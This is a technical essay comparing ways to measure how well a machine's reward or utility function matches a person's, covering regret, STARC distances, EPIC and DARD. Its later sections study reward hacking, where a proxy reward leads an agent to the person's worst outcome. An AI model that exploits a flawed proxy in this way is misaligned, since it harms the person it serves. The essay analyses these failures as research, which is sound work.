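In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate or defect. Suppose that both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. B always gets more by defecting, so a selfish B defects whatever A does. That leaves A with 0 instead of 3 if A cooperates, and 1 instead of 5 if A defects. B's alignment with A is 0 in both cases, because A gets the lower of the two amounts B could have given. If A cooperates while B defects, though, A's alignment with B is 1, because cooperating is the best A can do for B.

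B's own payoffs aren't in the formula. They matter only if we use them to predict what B will do, for example by assuming that B maximizes them. A selfless player can therefore be perfectly aligned with an opponent even in a zero-sum game.

Correlating the two players' payoffs measures the conflict built into the game, which is closer to the first view. In this prisoner's dilemma, the correlation over the four outcomes is −0.69. It is the same for both players and doesn't depend on how they behave, so it can't be used to tell the cooperator from the defector.

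Other proposals add the two players' payoffs together. One takes the highest total the players could reach and subtracts the sum of each player's best possible payoff. Here that is 6 − 10 = −4. Doubling all of B's payoffs changes the result to 10 − 15 = −5, even though B's preferences stay the same. Kosoy's measure doesn't have this problem, because it never adds one player's utility to another's.

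The measure breaks down when B's choice makes no difference to A, because the formula becomes 0/0. This happens in matching pennies, where A wins if two coins show the same side and B wins if they don't. In the usual solution, each player chooses heads half the time, so A wins half the time whatever B does. If B instead moves after seeing A's coin, B's choice affects A and the measure can be used again. When neither player's choices matter, Kosoy prefers to leave alignment undefined, since B could equally be called perfectly helpful or perfectly hostile. Normalised regret has the same problem in an environment that Gleave and colleagues describe, where the next state is random whatever the agent does. Regret there is 0, but normalised regret is undefined.

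A more basic objection is that the measure describes one choice, while we usually want to know about the agent who made it. When people call an AI system aligned, they mean that it would tend to act in their interest over a wide range of situations. We could answer the objection by treating everything the system will ever do as one huge game, with its whole program as its strategy. But the measure then loses much of its point, because asking for high alignment becomes the same as asking for a program that gives the person high expected utility. Supporters of the second view accept that result, but they still have to say which decisions belong in the game.

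### Matching an expert without learning the reward

Machine learning researchers judged systems by results in this way long before anyone proposed it as a measure of misalignment. In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published a method called apprenticeship learning, in which a program learns to do as well as an expert by watching the expert.

They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state. For a driver, these might be which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car. The program knows the features but not the weights. Let μ(π) be the list of expected discounted totals of each feature under policy π. If w is the list of weights, then

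J(π) = w · μ(π),

which means multiplying each total by its weight and adding up the products.

Now suppose the program finds a policy whose feature totals are within a distance ε of the expert's. If the length of w is at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|J(π) − J(expert)| = |w · (μ(π) − μ(expert))| ≤ ε.

This holds for every w of that length, including the true one, so the program does nearly as well as the expert without identifying the correct weights. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeatedly looks for the weights under which the expert most outperforms the policies found so far, trains a new policy for those weights, and stops when the expert's advantage is small. They used it in a driving simulator to copy several styles, including that of a driver who tried to hit as many cars as possible.

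Aiming for the right weights might be hopeless anyway. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a single policy is usually compatible with many reward functions, so some ambiguity remains however much data we have about that policy. The program also needs a model of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour, and the real relationship is very complicated. Apprenticeship learning avoids the first problem by not seeking a unique answer, but its guarantee applies only to the environment in which the feature totals match. Two sets of weights that both explain the expert's driving on a motorway could recommend quite different behaviour in a city.

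*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes a similar position on learned reward functions, which can fit the expert's demonstrations well and still produce a policy that fails at the task, sometimes by exploiting a loophole in the reward. It therefore recommends choosing reward functions by how well they reflect the task's objectives, not only by how well they fit the data.

### Scoring predictions by the decisions they lead to

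Operations researchers have applied the same idea to forecasts. Suppose a delivery company predicts the travel times on two roads and sends its van down the one that looks faster. The true times are 20 and 30 minutes.

| | Road 1 | Road 2 | Sum of squared errors | Road chosen | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True time | 20 | 30 | | | |
| Forecast X | 29 | 31 | 82 | 1 | 0 |
| Forecast Y | 24 | 23 | 65 | 2 | 10 |

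Forecast Y is more accurate by the usual standard, but forecast X leads to the better decision. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2022), Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas score a forecast by how much is lost by acting on it instead of making the best decision, which is 0 for X and 10 for Y. This is regret with a forecast in place of the machine's utility function. Training a model to reduce such a loss is called decision-focused learning.

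Regret has all the well-known faults of the loss. The near system illustrates this if we vary v, the value it gives to option 1, and keep its other values fixed. While v is below 100, the system picks option 100 and regret is 0, but once v is above 100, it picks option 1 and regret jumps to 99.

Regret is therefore flat everywhere except at v = 100. A learning program that adjusts v in small steps can't tell from a flat region which direction reduces regret. A tester who measures regret also can't distinguish a system with v = 5 from one with v = 99.9, because both have a regret of 0, although a tiny further error would lead the second to disaster.

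Regret jumps from its lowest possible value to its highest as v passes 100, but the correlation with the person's utilities is 0.942 to three decimal places at both v = 99.9 and v = 100.1. If testers have only a noisy estimate of what a system values, their estimate of its regret can be badly wrong.

When v is exactly 100, regret depends on how the system breaks the tie. In the most extreme case, the system values all 100 options equally. Its regret is then 0 if it breaks ties in the person's favour, 49.5 on average if it picks at random, and 99 in the worst case. Elmachtoub and Grigas assume the worst case, because otherwise a forecast of zero cost for everything could get a perfect score, since every decision would be optimal under it. For training, they replace the decision loss with a convex loss that is never smaller than the original. In their tests on shortest-path problems, models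 trained this way made better decisions than models trained on squared error when the true relationship was too complicated for the model to fit.

We could instead make the choice less abrupt by using Boltzmann rationality, where an agent picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), so better options are more likely but not certain. A β of zero gives completely random choices, and a very large β gives nearly perfect ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most common model of imperfect human choice in AI alignment research.

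If the near system chooses this way with β = 1, raising v from 99.9 to 100.1 increases its expected regret from about 36 to about 41, instead of from 0 to 99. But regret then loses some of the invariance that made it attractive, because multiplying the system's utilities by 4 now changes its behaviour, just as multiplying β by 4 would. To determine the expected regret, we would need to know β on the scale we used for the system's utilities, or observe how often the system picks each option.

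### The person's utility function

Measuring regret requires a utility function for the person but not for the machine, since observing the machine's choices is enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any utility function can represent what a person values.

One of their reasons is that people may be unable to compare some options. Someone choosing between a better-paid job and a job near their family may neither prefer one nor think them exactly equal. A utility function gives each job a number, so one must rank above the other or they must tie. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives such as giving each option a range of values. If the first job is worth between 4 and 8 and the second between 5 and 6, the regret from taking the first is between 0 and 2, and the regret from taking the second is between 0 and 3. We can't say which choice is better, so we can't apply a measure that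 needs a single best policy.

They also point out that preferences change with time and context, and that people often construct them on the spot from more basic reasons and values. A system could then have no regret when measured against someone's morning preferences and a lot when measured against their evening ones.

Inferring the utility function from behaviour is also difficult because people make mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), who showed that behaviour can't rule out some absurd explanations, even if we favour simple ones. One of these is that people are trying to get the opposite of what they want. If we replace u with −u, the best and worst policies trade places, and a normalised regret of r becomes 1 − r. The near system would go from the worst possible score to a perfect one.

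These objections limit where regret is meaningful, but they don't favour comparing utility functions directly, since that also requires a utility function for the person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Planning a delivery route, where regret is measured in minutes lost, seems to qualify. For a general-purpose assistant, they want to replace the person's preferences with standards suited to the role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. One could still measure how far a system falls short of those standards, but that wouldn't be the person's regret.

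### Whose beliefs set the expectations

Calculating expected utility requires probabilities, even when the utility function is perfect. Everitt and Hutter use the true environment's probabilities, which nobody knows exactly. An AI system that maximises a person's utility will use its own beliefs, which the person may not share.

In *Policy Alignment* (2018), Abram Demski argues that a system can know someone's utility function exactly, maximise it according to the system's own beliefs, and still not be aligned with that person. Demski's reason is that people want a helper to do what they would want it to do. The system should therefore take the action with the highest expected utility according to the person's beliefs about what will follow if the system acts that way on the evidence it has.

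Suppose a plan is worth 100 to a person if it works and −100 if it fails, and doing nothing is worth 0. The person thinks the plan has a 20% chance of working, which gives it an expected value of −60. The system thinks it has a 90% chance, which gives it an expected value of 80. They have no time to discuss the plan or test it. A system that maximises the person's expected utility under its own beliefs carries out the plan. The regret is then 60 by the person's beliefs and 0 by the system's. If the system does nothing instead, the regret is 0 by the person's beliefs and 80 by the system's.

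Demski also avoids separating the person's utilities from their beliefs because their choices may not be enough to tell the two apart. Someone who ignores all evidence that love isn't real might think a world without love is extremely unlikely, or might not care what happens in one. They would make the same choices either way. In a framework developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, one can change an agent's probabilities and utilities together without changing any of its decisions. Following the person's own expectations avoids having to pick one description.

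The obvious objection is that human beliefs are often poor. One critic gave the example of a system that can predict tomorrow's winning lottery numbers, and argued that it should buy the ticket even if its owner, unaware of this ability, would object. Demski replied that this depends on how reliable the owner thinks the system's lottery predictions are. An owner who trusts them will approve of a policy of buying tickets when the system's confidence is high, but one who doesn't has no reason to want it to buy any. Even if a prediction is correct, the second owner can't distinguish it from a confident mistake.

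This seems a good reply about what a system should be allowed to do, but it's less convincing as an account of how well the system served its owner. If the ticket wins, the owner is better off, and a measure that records a loss because of what the owner believed beforehand is no longer measuring results. Under Demski's proposal, the system also still relies on its own beliefs to estimate what the person believes and wants. Demski concedes this but thinks the danger is smaller, because a system that knows people would strongly object to a plan won't carry it out, however good it thinks the plan is.

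Beliefs also affect what we count as the best available policy. Suppose a prize worth 1 is in one of two sealed boxes, and the system has no way to find out which. Picking either box is worth 0.5, and no available policy is worth more, so the system's regret is 0. Researchers who study learning often use a stricter benchmark. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* defines Bayesian regret by comparing the agent with a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. The reference agent would get the prize every time, so the system's regret is 0.5 even though its goals are exactly right and it had no better policy available.

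## The third view: compare how the two parties rank every policy

Regret depends on the one policy the system ends up following, which can be hard to predict. Training often stops before it reaches the best policy, and a small improvement in the training method can lead to very different behaviour. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a key reason for looking at every policy an agent might adopt on the way. *STARC* (Skalse and colleagues) turns the idea into a standard for comparing reward functions. It treats two functions as equivalent exactly when they rank all policies the same way, including policies that choose at random.

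### Changes that leave the ranking alone

In a fixed environment, multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks policies, and neither does potential shaping. A third change, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution after the symbol for the next state, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. Suppose pressing a button turns on a red light or a green light with equal probability. A reward of 4 for red and 0 for green has the same expected value as a reward of 2 for each, so no policy's expected return changes. S′-redistribution can also assign any reward to a step that can never happen. Two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

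We can check this by hand using a small process from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It has two states, which we can call the kitchen and the hall. At each step a robot chooses which room to be in next, and it always gets there. The robot starts in either room with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.5. The reward functions below are made up for illustration. The person wants the robot in the kitchen.

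| Move | Person | Person, shaped | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The second column adds potential shaping to the first, with a potential of 2 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall. There are four policies that don't randomise, with these expected returns:

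| Policy | Person | Person, shaped | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to the kitchen | 2 | 1 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Switch rooms every step | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always go to the hall | 0 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.85 |

Shaping lowers every return by 1, so it doesn't change the order of the policies. Both robots, like the person, rank always going to the kitchen first, but the two robots rank the other policies differently. Robot B prefers always going to the hall to switching repeatedly, the reverse of the person's preference.

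Robot B shows that rewards can still vary widely if we preserve only the best policy. Its rewards for going to the kitchen match the person's, but the other two could each be any number below 1, even −1,000, without changing its best policy. In Skalse and Abate's general recipe for such changes, we pick any new value for each state, set the rewards of the optimal actions to fit those values, and give every other action any reward lower than the one that would fit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) mentions the extreme case of a reward of zero everywhere, which is consistent with any policy if the actions that the policy doesn't take can be optimal too.

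Preserving the whole ordering is much more restrictive. In this process, the reward for going to the kitchen must differ from the reward for going to the hall by the same amount in both rooms, so any three of the four rewards determine the fourth.

### Building a STARC metric by hand

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between reward functions, computed in three steps. The first step, canonicalising, replaces each reward function with a standard representative, so that shaping and redistribution no longer matter. The second, normalising, removes the scale. The third measures an ordinary distance between the results.

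One way to canonicalise uses a fixed policy π and its value function V, where V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under π. For each state and action, the canonical reward is

c(s, a) = expected reward + γ · expected V(next state) − V(s).

Skalse and colleagues call this Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL. We can use any policy for π as long as we use the same one for both functions. Here π is the policy in which the robot tosses a fair coin at every step.

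Under this policy, the shaped version of the person's function gives the kitchen a value of −1 and the hall a value of 1. The canonical reward for staying in the kitchen is 0 + 0.5 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.5, and the reward for moving to the hall is −2 + 0.5 × 1 − (−1) = −0.5. The unshaped function gives both rooms a value of 1, so its canonical reward for staying in the kitchen is also 1 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 0.5. The two match because shaping changes the rewards and the values by amounts that cancel in the canonical reward.

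For Robot A, both rooms have a value of 3, and the canonical rewards are 1.5, −1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. We normalise these rewards by dividing them by their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), which is √5. The person's canonical rewards already have an L2 norm of 1.

| Move | Person | Person, shaped | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
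| Kitchen to hall | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.671 | −0.687 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.224 | −0.169 |
| Stay in the hall | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.224 | 0.169 |
| L2 distance from the person | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.98 |

This distance runs from 0, for identical orderings, to 2, for exactly opposite ones. Unrelated functions are about 1.41 apart.

The 100-option example has only one state, so canonicalising just subtracts the mean. The distance is then twice the Pearson distance, which gives 0.345 for the near system and 1.970 for the far system. For a single choice, this version of the third view is the same as the first, because a ranking of all lotteries over the options determines the utility function up to scale and zero point. The two views differ only when the environment limits which sequences of steps a policy can produce.

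### Soundness and completeness

Let J be the person's expected return and J_M the machine's. Suppose the machine moves from a policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that it likes at least as much. The worst-case regret W is the most the person could lose from such a move, as a share of the gap between their best and worst policies:

W = max [J(π₁) − J(π₂)] / [J(π*) − J(π₋)], over all pairs with J_M(π₂) ≥ J_M(π₁).

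A distance d is sound if there is a constant U, the same for all pairs of reward functions in the environment, such that W ≤ U · d. This rules out false positives, in which a tester finds a small distance but some policy change that the machine prefers would greatly harm the person. A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that W ≥ L · d. This rules out false negatives, in which the distance is large but no such change could do much harm. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is both sound and complete.

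Completeness is the less obvious of the two properties. We can describe each policy by how often it takes each step, with later steps discounted. A policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that step, so each reward function defines a direction in which returns rise fastest. If the person's direction differs from the machine's, some pairs of policies have equal returns under the machine's reward function but not under the person's. The larger the angle between the two directions, the more the person can lose. A STARC distance measures that angle, up to constant factors.

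Any two distances that are sound and complete differ by at most constant factors. If d₁ is complete and d₂ is sound, then L₁d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Swapping their roles bounds d₂ by a constant multiple of d₁. Skalse and colleagues conclude that we should not expect any substantial improvement on STARC.

The strength of that conclusion depends on the constants, so a small STARC distance is reassuring only if U is known. The near system prefers option 1 to option 100, so its W is 1. The far system prefers option 1 to option 99, a loss to the person of 98 out of a possible 99, so its W is at least 0.99. In the worst case the two systems are about equally bad, yet one distance is almost six times the other. The constants also grow with the size of the environment. If the near system had a million options and made the same single error, its distance would be about 0.0035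 while W stayed at 1, so U would have to be at least 288.

### What was wrong with EPIC and DARD

EPIC removes shaping but not redistribution, and Skalse and colleagues prove that it is neither sound nor complete by their definitions. Gleave and colleagues' upper bound on regret still holds, but it is proportional to the overall size of the rewards, which can be huge even when the choice of policy barely affects the return.

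The two-room process shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the person's function gives 1 for choosing the kitchen and arriving there, and a third robot's function gives −1. Both functions give 100 for the impossible step of choosing the kitchen and ending up in the hall, and 0 for everything else. If we weight all steps equally, the impossible step dominates the correlation and the EPIC distance is only 0.009, even though the robot always goes to the hall, which is the person's worst policy. VAL averages only over next states that can occur, so with VAL the distance is 2, the largest possible.

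EPIC can also give a positive distance between two reward functions that rank policies identically in every environment. For example, suppose two functions reward only one action in one state. One gives most of its reward when the action leads back to the same state, and the other when it leads elsewhere. Both rank policies by how often the policies take that action in that state.

Blake Wulfe and colleagues had already tried to fix the problem of impossible steps in 2022 with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD. It replaces most of EPIC's random states with states that the agent could reach next. But the last term in its formula can still include impossible steps. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states that follow each other in a fixed loop, whatever the agent does. Two reward functions that are zero on every possible step and differ only on impossible ones get a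 positive DARD distance, although every policy gets zero reward under both. Wulfe and colleagues also did not prove any limit on regret for DARD.

Gleave and colleagues included impossible steps on purpose, so part of this dispute is about whether a distance should describe one environment or many.

### How well the distances predict regret

To test the distances, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Two random reward functions are nearly always unrelated, so the researchers also took 16 steps along the line from one to the other to get closer pairs. This gave 49,152 pairs. For each pair, they calculated the normalised regret of each function's optimal policy under the other function, then averaged the two results.

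| Canonicalisation | Normalisation and distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | L2 | 0.778 |
| DARD | L2 | 0.782 |
| VAL (STARC) | L2 | 0.856 |
| VAL (STARC) | L1 | 0.873 |
| DARD | L1, distance weighted by transition probability | 0.861 |
| VAL without removing redistribution | L1, distance weighted by transition probability | 0.876 |

The L1 norm adds up absolute values instead of squares. VAL did better than EPIC's method in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. But the last two rows suggest that much of this advantage comes from ignoring impossible steps, since weighting by transition probability also ignores them. The method with the best score isn't a true STARC metric. Normalising was essential, since without it no version of VAL had a correlation above 0.171.

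The theorems concern the worst case over all pairs of policies, but this experiment measured regret only for optimal policies. It is therefore separate evidence that a distance based on the whole ordering can predict what the second view measures, at least in random environments. Such environments seldom contain a reward function built like the near system's.

The second experiment used Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. Skalse and colleagues used sampling to estimate distances from the true reward.

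| Reward function compared with the true one | Estimated L2 distance |
|---|---|
| Same reward with random shaping | 0.897 |
| Extra, less important target | 1.257 |
| Random | 1.378 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.706 |

The order is right, but the first distance should be 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to a sum of absolute values in the estimate, which makes all noise positive. But the estimate for exactly opposite functions is too low, since they should be 2 apart, and positive noise alone can't explain that. Noise seems to have pulled both estimates towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated functions. A tester could use such estimates to rank several reward models, but not to decide whether any one of them is close enough to the truth.

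Another difficulty is that VAL needs a value function, and calculating one can take about as much work as training a policy, which these distances were supposed to avoid. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point this out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, and also show that EPIC and DARD become unreliable when testers have seen only a small part of the environment. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable steps, but an agent that moves only to neighbouring cells makes fewer than 400 of them. In a test with eight states, they applied random shaping to a constant reward and checked whether EPIC's standard form removed it. With every step sampled, the result never varied. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with about 33% of the steps missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

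Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, averages mainly over steps that follow the same pattern as the sampled ones. They prove an upper limit on regret for it. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances mainly for testing on datasets that contain the true reward.

### When a proxy can mislead at all

A proxy is a reward function that stands in for the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. If no such policies exist, a change that improves a policy by the proxy can never make it worse by the true reward. They prove that when the agent can use any policy, including random ones, this holds only in the trivial cases where the two functions rank all policies identically or one of them assigns every policy the same value.

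Robot A shows why. Any policy is worth the same to the person as some lottery between their best policy and their worst. The person values staying put at 1 on a range from 0 to 2, the same as a lottery with a 50% chance of always going to the kitchen and a 50% chance of always going to the hall. Robot A values staying put at 4 on a range from 1.5 to 5.5, the same as a lottery with a 62.5% chance of the kitchen. A lottery with a 60% chance of the kitchen falls between these two. The person values it at 1.2 and prefers it to staying put, but Robot A values it at 3.9 and prefers staying put. Such a lottery exists unless the two percentages match for every policy, in which case the two orderings are the same.

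The same result holds even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy. But limiting the agent to a finite list of policies helps. Among the four policies that don't randomise, Robot A never reverses the person's ranking and only breaks a tie, so that pair is unhackable. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that every finite list with at least two really different policies allows some non-trivial proxy of this kind.

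A reward must be chosen carefully to avoid reversing a person's preferences. In one example, the person values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A robot rewarded for cleaning just the attic and bedroom never prefers a result the person likes less. A robot rewarded only for the attic would rather clean the attic than the other two rooms together, but the person would prefer the two rooms.

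They conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable. They recommend training a policy with them in a controlled setting, then checking that policy before anyone relies on it.

They also concede that the definition is arguably too strict. It counts policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, even when an agent is unlikely to find them. For example, a reward function for washing dishes would undervalue solving climate change, but this hardly matters because an agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change. They suggest ignoring reversals that reduce the true reward by less than some small amount, or weighting each reversal by how likely the agent is to encounter it during training.

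*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking for realistic cases, where proxies for complex tasks are nearly always wrong somewhere. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but optimising the proxy leaves the person worse off than the reference policy would. The near system meets this definition if the reference policy is a random choice, because its utilities correlate strongly with the person's but it picks their worst option. Robot A is hackable under the 2022 definition but not under this one, because optimising its reward gives the person their best policy.

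### Comparing a person's own rankings

The distances discussed so far all need the person's reward function. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask the person for a ranking instead. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares how a person ranks a set of runs, or gambles between runs, with how a reward function ranks them. It uses a standard measure of agreement between rankings, Kendall's tau-b:

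(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)].

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

In their example, a car's reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The three outcomes and the gamble form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The reward for a crash would have to be below −90 for the function to rank staying parked above the gamble.

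The coefficient doesn't change under positive scaling. Potential shaping can't change it either, provided the runs in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people with reinforcement learning experience. They chose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that looks for food and water on a small grid. In every round, participants saw 12 runs that a "domain expert" had ranked, and in some rounds they also saw each function's coefficient, with or without a plot of the two rankings.

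| | Reward functions only | With coefficient | With coefficient and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Share of choices that led to better policies | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Average time in seconds | 661 | 334 | 393 |

The improvements in workload and choices were statistically significant, but the savings in time were not. When asked which information was most useful, 82% chose a version with the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues generated the expert's ranking from the task's own score rather than asking a person, and they used the same score to decide which policies were better. So the study shows that people choose well when they have a summary of a perfectly consistent ranking. Real experts would be less consistent, and the times don't include the work of ranking the runs.

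The coefficient also gives every pair equal weight, however much is at stake. As with correlation, the near system gets an almost perfect score even though it picks the worst option. It reverses only 99 of the 4,950 pairs among the 100 options, so it scores 0.96. The far system reverses all but 99 and scores −0.96.

### The price of counting every policy

Robot A always goes to the kitchen, so the person loses nothing, but its STARC distance from the person is 0.46 and its worst-case regret is 0.4. The worst case involves two poor policies. The first switches rooms at every step, which is worth 1 to the person and 2 to the robot. The second chooses at random at the start, either staying put forever, with a one-in-five chance, or always going to the hall. It is also worth 2 to the robot but only 0.2 to the person. A competent robot would never adopt either policy, because it can always go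 to the kitchen. The disagreement matters if training stops early or someone locks the kitchen door, so a tester who expects neither has little reason to count it.

A STARC distance also describes only one environment. Suppose a fourth robot's reward function matches the person's except that it gives −100 for choosing the kitchen and ending up in the hall. If the robot always reaches the room it chooses, the distance is 0. Now suppose the kitchen door jams 5% of the time, leaving the robot in the hall. Choosing the kitchen then has an expected reward of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05 for the robot, so it always goes to the hall. The distance rises from 0 to 2, although neither reward function has changed.

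Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation, because testers can use the transitions of whatever environment they want to evaluate, and VAL only requires them to sample from it. That works if the tester knows where the robot will operate, but a tester who sampled only while the door worked would have measured a distance of 0 and had no warning of the change.

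## Does a small gap between utility functions guarantee a small loss?

A small gap guarantees a small loss if no single error is large. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves that if the machine's reward for every step is within ε of the person's reward for that step, the person loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) under the machine's optimal policy.

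The proof is like the one for EPIC's bound, but it needs no factor for coverage. If each step's error is at most ε, the person's and the machine's returns for any policy differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). The machine's return for its own policy is at least as high as its return for the person's best policy, so the regret is at most the sum of the differences for the two policies, which is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

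An example with two actions shows that this bound is tight. The person values one action at 1 and the other at 1 − 2ε, and the machine values both at 1 − ε. The machine is never wrong by more than ε, but it is indifferent between the actions, so it may take the worse one forever. The person would lose 2ε at every step, or 2ε/(1 − γ) in total.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this is only 2% of the highest possible return, which is 100. But in this example the person's best policy is worth 100 and their worst is worth 98, so the machine has a normalised regret of 1. An error is small enough only if it is small compared with the differences in value between the available policies.

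The errors also depend on how we write down the machine's rewards. Rescaling or shaping the rewards doesn't change the machine's policy, so we can use the version whose largest error is smallest. For the system with utilities of 4u + 1, that version's largest error is 0.

Errors can cause a loss even when they are random. Tětek and colleagues consider a machine whose error at each step is ε up or ε down with equal probability, capped so that rewards stay between 0 and 1. In the two-action example, the machine undervalues the better action and overvalues the worse one a quarter of the time, which makes them look equal. If it picks the worse action whenever they tie, its expected loss is ε/(2(1 − γ)), a quarter of the worst case.

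### Why a small average error isn't enough

The near system's utilities differ from the person's by 1 on average, but by 100 on option 1, and the person loses 99. If we subtract 50 from all the system's utilities, the largest error falls to 50. The decision is a single step, so γ is 0 and the bound is 100, just above the actual loss.

The average error limits the largest error only if every option has enough weight in the average. Suppose the average error is δ and every option has a probability of at least p in the test distribution. Then no error can exceed δ/p, so regret is at most 2δ/p. With 100 equally weighted options, this bound guarantees a regret of at most 1 only if the average error is 0.005 or less. The near system's average error is 200 times that.

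The problem can be much worse when the average weights options unequally. If option 1 appears once in a million test cases, the near system's average error is only 0.0001, but it still picks option 1 when someone offers it. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Lukas Fluri and colleagues call this an error-regret mismatch. They prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed expected error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret.

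The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a similar point in a comment on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about a paper of the same name. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure tends to stop being good once people aim for it. Wentworth noted that using an approximation that is within ε everywhere loses at most 2ε in a single decision, and argued that real cases of Goodhart's law involve proxies that are not even roughly right outside some range. One example was a British reward for dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes. The number of dead snakes may have been a good measure of progress until the farms appeared. Another commenter called the 2ε/(1 − γ) bound "horrible" even for practical purposes.

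### When a machine treats means as ends

The three-state example from Marklund and colleagues shows how a common kind of error can do this much damage. Each step is worth 0 in the common state, −1 in the middle state and M in the goal state. The agent has a small chance q of leaving the common state at each step.

If the agent always moves on, an average round trip takes 1/q steps in the common state, one in the middle state and one at the goal. It earns M − 1, so the average reward per step is

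(M − 1)/(1/q + 2) = q(M − 1)/(1 + 2q).

With M = 100 and q = 0.01, this is 0.97. The worst policy stays in the middle state and earns −1 per step.

Now let the machine's rewards for the common state, middle state and goal be r₁, r₂ and r₃. Staying in the middle state earns r₂ per step, while always moving on earns (r₁ + qr₂ + qr₃)/(1 + 2q). Staying is therefore better by the machine's lights if

r₂ > (r₁ + qr₃)/(1 + q).

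The agent must also prefer the middle state to staying in the common one, so r₂ must be greater than r₁. If the machine has the correct rewards for the common state and the goal, it stays in the middle state whenever r₂ is above 0.99. An error of about 2 in one state's reward is enough to keep it there, although the rewards span a range of 101.

People might make such an error by confusing a state's reward with its value, which also includes the rewards that the state leads to. Here, a state's value is how much better the future looks from that state than from the common state, if the agent follows the best policy. The common state therefore has a value of 0, and the middle state has a value of 97.1 because it is one step from the goal.

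| | Common state | Middle state | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| Value | 0 | 97.1 | 99.0 |
| 97% reward and 3% value | 0 | 1.9 | 100.0 |

The mixture in the last row has a correlation of 0.9997 with the true reward if all three states have equal weight, but an agent that maximises it stays in the middle state forever. With these values of M and q, the agent stays there once value makes up a little over 2% of the mixture.

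This fits the 2ε bound, because the error is large compared with what any policy can achieve. The agent can visit the goal only rarely, so the best and worst policies differ by just 1.97 per step. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of value w, however small, the agent ends up with the worst policy if M is large enough and q small enough. Their proof requires q below w/3 and M above 9/w². For a share of 1%, M must be above 90,000, although the example shows that much smaller rewards can suffice.

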